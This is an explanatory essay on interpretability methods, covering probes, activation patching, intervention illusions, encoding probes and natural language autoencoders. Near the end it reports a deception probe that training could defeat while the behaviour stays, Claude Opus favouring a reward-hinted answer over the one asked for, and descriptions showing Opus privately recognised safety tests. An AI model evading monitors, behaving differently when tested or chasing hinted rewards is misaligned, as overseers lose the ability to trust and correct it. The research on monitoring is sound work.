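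The fifth applies to all of them. A probe learns how to interpret the hidden states from its training labels, which the model's output step doesn't get. For a letter count, Datta and colleagues could train a similar classifier on the model's probabilities for "1", "2" and "3". If it did as well as the probe, the count would already be recoverable from those probabilities, and the model would be answering wrongly because of a bias towards certain numbers.

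An intervention that uses only the model's own states, such as back-patching, avoids the problem of labels altogether, because it involves no trained probe.

### Unused or outweighed

If a probe passes all these tests and the model still answers wrongly, the information the probe found may have had no effect on the output, or it may have raised the right answer's score, but not enough for the model to choose it.

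In the two-key task, a model might give final scores of 11 to "banana", 9 to "apple" and 3 to every other word. Its answer is wrong, but something has raised "apple" six points above the remaining words. Researchers can test whether that was the assignment to KEY1 by removing it and leaving "apple" elsewhere in the prompt. The model was using the assignment if the score for "apple" falls, and only responding to the word's presence if the score stays at 9.

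Karim and colleagues describe the model's errors as cases where information is "present but not used", but they define used information by how much the model's chosen word reveals about the right one. On that definition, information that raises the score of "apple" counts as unused if the model still chooses another word. Their measurements suggest that the right word competes with other words. In a related run with 128 filler tokens, the right word led its best competitor by 5.1 on average and the model was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With 256 tokens the right word trailed by 1.8, and with 512 by 7.3. The probe's accuracy also fell as the filler grew, so the information seems to have become both harder to read and less influential.

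The letter-counting errors probably arise in a similar way to Llama 3.1's errors on "not", where late shortcuts outweighed information that was moving the answer in the right direction. Datta and colleagues ran their patching experiments only on prompts where the model favoured the right count and changing the word or letter weakened that preference. In those cases the output did respond to the spelling, even if a bias towards "1" decided many others.

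The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples may reflect a different kind of failure. If the model recognises "Volvo Buses" only after reading it, then on the failing run it had not retrieved the correct answer, so the wrong answer did not outweigh it. Probing the model's state at the end of the question, before any answer, would help to separate the two cases.

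## What reading a model's representations can establish

Probing a model at the end of a question would show whether the answer can be decoded there, but would not by itself show what the model knows or uses. Researchers often draw four conclusions about knowledge or use from probes and outputs, and earlier experiments provide a counterexample to each.

### Four inferences

| Finding | Tempting conclusion | Counterexample | Further evidence needed |
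|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the information | The model uses it | BERT predicted visible words just as well after erasure of phrase boundaries from its last layer | Changing the information changes the output, and an equally large change to something else does not |
| A probe cannot decode it | The model does not encode it | Linear probes missed black and white discs in Othello-GPT but found "mine" and "theirs" | Other probes, labels, layers and positions also fail |
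| The output stays the same after a removal | The model does not use the information | If y = max(a, b), deleting either number from (1, 1) changes nothing | The removal was complete, and no other cue could have given the same output |
| The output is wrong | The model does not know the answer | Back-patching repaired nearly half of Llama 3's failures on two-hop questions | The model also fails with other wordings, with written reasoning and after training on similar questions |

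Researchers can only claim that information is absent in a particular form, and the form that matters is one that later layers could easily read. The vectors entering the first layer identify every token, so a powerful enough classifier could compute anything that follows from the text, including the colour of every Othello disc. To check that a probe would have detected the information, a researcher can add a known signal of similar size to the hidden states and see whether the probe finds it. Information can also be missing from a hidden state but present in the weights, like the employers that Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models could reproduce but not retrieve from a name.

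*Single-Position Intervention Fails* tested Llama-3.2-3B on prompts where it had to infer a task from a few worked examples. Linear probes identified the task from single positions with 100 per cent accuracy, but replacing the hidden state at one position never made the model switch to another task, in any of its 28 layers. The paper concludes that the model encodes the task across many positions, so changing one of them isn't enough, rather than that the model doesn't use the information.

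Whether a model "knows" an answer depends partly on the standard used, since it may recognise an answer it never produces. A fair test can help the model with the format but must not supply the answer, as multiple-choice questions do. One way to do this is to train the model on questions about other people first. After such training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models that had seen only one biography per person still got 90 per cent of questions wrong. This result is much better evidence than one failed prompt would be that the models could not retrieve the facts from a person's name.

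### Why models carry information they do not use

A property can be decodable simply because it was in the input. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so whatever a word's initial vector encodes tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it. Ravichander and colleagues trained simpler models on sentences whose tense never varied, and information about tense persisted in a similar way.

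A property can also be decodable because it correlates with something the model needs. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words belong almost exclusively to one part of speech. A model that only needs to identify these words will therefore also encode their part of speech.

Probes can also find information in one layer that affects the output only from a different layer. The vision transformers in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* have an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. Probes could recover the number of objects from this token's state in the middle layers, but replacing the state affected the answer only in the final layers.

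Models that read from left to right may also keep information for later words. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why training a model to predict the next token would lead it to compute anything else. They identified three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position:

- **Direct learning:** the feature helps predict the next token.
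- **Pre-caching:** attention at later positions reads the feature, so errors on later tokens also change how the model computes it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the model applies the same weights at every position, so it also computes a feature where only other positions need it.

Together these account for the entire training signal. The researchers could block pre-caching by preventing later errors from adjusting earlier states, and they could block circuit sharing by using separate weights for the beginning and end of a text.

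In one artificial task, a string starts with random tokens and continues with whichever of them was most common. During the random part, tracking the most common token doesn't help predict the next one. Probes could still find the most common token in ordinary models, but they did worst when the researchers had blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing. In a harder task that needs two rounds of attention, models without pre-caching could not learn the solution.

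For Othello, the researchers compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that do not. They trained a model twice from the same starting weights, on the same games in the same order. During the second run, they measured how far each part of the training signal moved the encoding of the board towards its final form. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in arbitrary units.

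| Source of the feature | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model encoded squares that do not affect the next move mainly because of circuit sharing, with a smaller contribution from pre-caching and no measurable contribution from direct learning. Probes read these squares less accurately, especially in deeper layers. This helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found networks whose reconstructed boards contained mistakes but still implied the right legal moves.

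Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability) from 2.53 to 3.29, so the correct token typically got about half as much probability. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with and without pre-caching, so the models had learned simple syntax mainly because it helps predict the very next word.

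Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers instead switched off individual features and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features whose effects fell most heavily on either the next token or later tokens were more likely than others to involve code or other formal text. Features that mainly affected later tokens were, if anything, less useful for linearly predicting words a few tokens ahead. A probe's success in predicting a future word from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the word for later, because neighbouring words often depend on the same features.

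This study defines a feature as useless for the next token if a perfect predictor could predict that token equally well without it. A trained model is not a perfect predictor, so its next prediction may still depend on such a feature. The results also imply that a test of use will miss information the model keeps for later tokens if it changes a hidden state and measures only the next token.

### When interventions mislead

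Canby and colleagues' two conditions, completeness and selectivity, guard against interventions that leave some of the target information in place or change other information. But an intervention can also appear to succeed by activating a part of the model that normally does nothing.

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, (a, b, c), and the rest of the model computes y = 2b + c. In normal runs, a and c both equal the input and b is always 0, so the output equals c. The output doesn't depend on a. Changing b would change the output, but b stays at 0 in normal runs.

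| State | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

To patch the direction (1, 1, 0), a researcher gives the first state the same average of a and b as the second. That average is 0.5 for input 1 and 2.5 for input 5, so the patch adds 2 to both a and b. The output becomes exactly 5, even though this direction does not carry the input through the model. The patch turns a difference in a, which the model ignores, into a change that switches on b.

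Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They reported real examples in GPT-2 on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the GPT-2 examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

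The reply is partly right, because a direction that researchers learn from data will often include a part that the next layer ignores, even if the rest carries the right information. The toy example still justifies two checks. The first is to patch *a* and *b* separately. Neither patch has an effect alone, which shows that the result depends on combining them. The second is to compare the patched state with the states the model reaches by itself. The patched state (3, 2, 1) is unlike any of them.

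An intervention can have the expected effect without establishing what the altered information represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* studied how three language models check arithmetic. It used distributed alignment search, a method trained to find a part of the hidden state that acts like a chosen variable when swapped between runs. The search found a part that seemed to represent whether a sum was correct, and changing it could turn wrong judgements into right ones. On new examples, however, a probe of that part could perfectly recover the answer the model was about to give, but not whether the sum was correct. Changing the planned answer will also correct some mistakes, so researchers can only separate truth from the planned answer by testing examples the model gets wrong.

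A flexible enough search can also make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it does not. To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers map the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing a variable through the map has the effect it would have in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network can pass as implementing any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps scored 100 per cent on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

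Powerful probes have the same problem. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test harder to pass, but the model may encode the information nonlinearly. No general principle determines how complicated the map should be. At the least, researchers can run the same procedure on an untrained network, as they do with probes.

### Rebuilding hidden states from known properties

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much a property shapes the hidden state. Shen and colleagues trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These figures don't show that the speaker shapes the hidden state more than the speech sound does, because the two tasks have different labels and may not be equally hard.

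Their alternative, the encoding probe, works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the hidden state from known properties such as parts of speech, positions in the sentence and fixed word vectors. They measure how much of the variation in the hidden states the regression leaves unexplained, then refit it without one group of properties and measure again. Suppose 40 per cent is unexplained with every property included, 43 per cent without syntax and 60 per cent without word vectors. Syntax then accounts for 3 percentage points of the variation that the other properties cannot explain, and word vectors account for 20.

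Shen and colleagues report that syntax and word vectors made independent contributions in their experiments on text and speech models. This is useful evidence against the view that syntax probes succeed only by recognising words. But the result depends on which properties the regression includes, because some of the contribution attributed to syntax may come from correlated properties that the researchers left out.

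As they acknowledge, the method also can't show what role a property plays in the model's computations. In the earlier example with h = (a, b) and y = 3a, b could vary a thousand times as much as a. It would then account for almost all the variation in h without affecting y.

### Alarms and explanations

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Someone worried about privacy may only need to know that a speech model's hidden states reveal who is speaking. A probe used to detect deception only has to respond when deception occurs and seldom at other times. It can do this by detecting a by-product of deception, as a smoke alarm detects a fire by its smoke.

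Even so, a reliable alarm is hard to build. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 90 per cent of those cases while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The correlation must also hold for new kinds of text, but the probes that Orgad and colleagues trained to detect errors often failed to transfer. The correlation could also break if developers train the model to avoid setting off the alarm, since the model may lose the by-product that the probe detects but keep the behaviour.

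Explaining, steering or auditing a model usually requires evidence that the model uses the information in its representations. For example, erasing demographic information from the representations will not remove a bias from decisions that don't depend on that information.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether Mistral-7B uses demographic identity when it predicts people's survey answers. The study covered 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani measured how different each pair of groups was in Pew Research Center surveys and in the model's hidden states, then correlated the two sets of differences. The best attention heads reached correlations of about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income. For race and religion, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32. These figures are corrected for picking the best of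 more than a thousand locations.

The model's answers barely reflected this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not towards the new group's real answers. This replacement leaves no trace of the old identity in the hidden states, as an incomplete intervention on them could, so the result is good evidence that Mistral's answers to these questions hardly depend on the stated identity.

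Robbani's patching results are less conclusive. Patching had its clearest effect for a type of group whose hidden states matched the surveys poorly, while the type that matched best showed no significant effect after correction for testing every layer. But each type had only 12 pairs of groups, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

A probe on a single attention head came 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey results than the model did, but it recovered almost none of the differences between groups on individual questions. The probe was trained on the survey answers of other groups, so much of its advantage may come from learning the typical answer to each question, an opportunity the model did not have.

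*Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) also distinguishes between whether a large language model represents demographic information and whether that information affects its outputs. But *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan and colleagues, 2025) reports that patching gender information in three open models could change clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression. Identity may therefore affect a model's clinical predictions even if there is evidence that it doesn't affect the model's answers to survey questions.

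Researchers can sometimes show that information can affect a model's output without showing that it normally does. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction in the hidden states of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 that represents a user's expertise. They averaged the states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. Mentioning a user's demographic group shifted the state along this direction, sometimes without changing the reading level of the model's answers. The evidence for race and gender is unclear because the paper's text describes such shifts, but the caption of its main chart reports no significant differences.

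In a hiring task, pushing the state towards the beginner end of this direction cut the share of candidates Llama 3 8B would hire from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent, and the share Gemma 2 9B would hire from 78.4 to 52.7 per cent. The direction can affect hiring decisions, but a demographic detail may shift the state much less than the researchers did. They could apply a shift no larger than the one the detail causes to test whether it still affects decisions.

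Even when a model uses a feature, removing it may not have the desired effect. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing features selected for their effect on the output reduced gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise names. For stereotypes about education, removing features selected this way increased overall bias, and selecting them by correlation worked better.

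### Translating hidden states into text

An ordinary probe tests for one property a researcher chose in advance. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead describe a hidden state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write the description and another to rebuild the hidden state from it. A description scores higher when the rebuilt state is closer to the original.

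The rebuilt states accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. As with the encoding probe, this doesn't show how much the output depends on the rest. The descriptions also contained many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

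The researchers therefore used some descriptions to design interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state after that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

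Another experiment makes it less plausible that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Opus was asked for an odd number, but the prompt also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference made odd numbers more common, even though the edit contained no instruction to give one.

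The descriptions also sometimes indicated that Opus had recognised a safety test even when it had not written this down. Such indications were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The descriptions flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. These results support using the descriptions to detect suspicion of a test, but they do not establish whether that suspicion changed what the model did. Sood draws the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, after comparing two such tools with linear probes.

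Anthropic has made monitoring models' internal activity a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.
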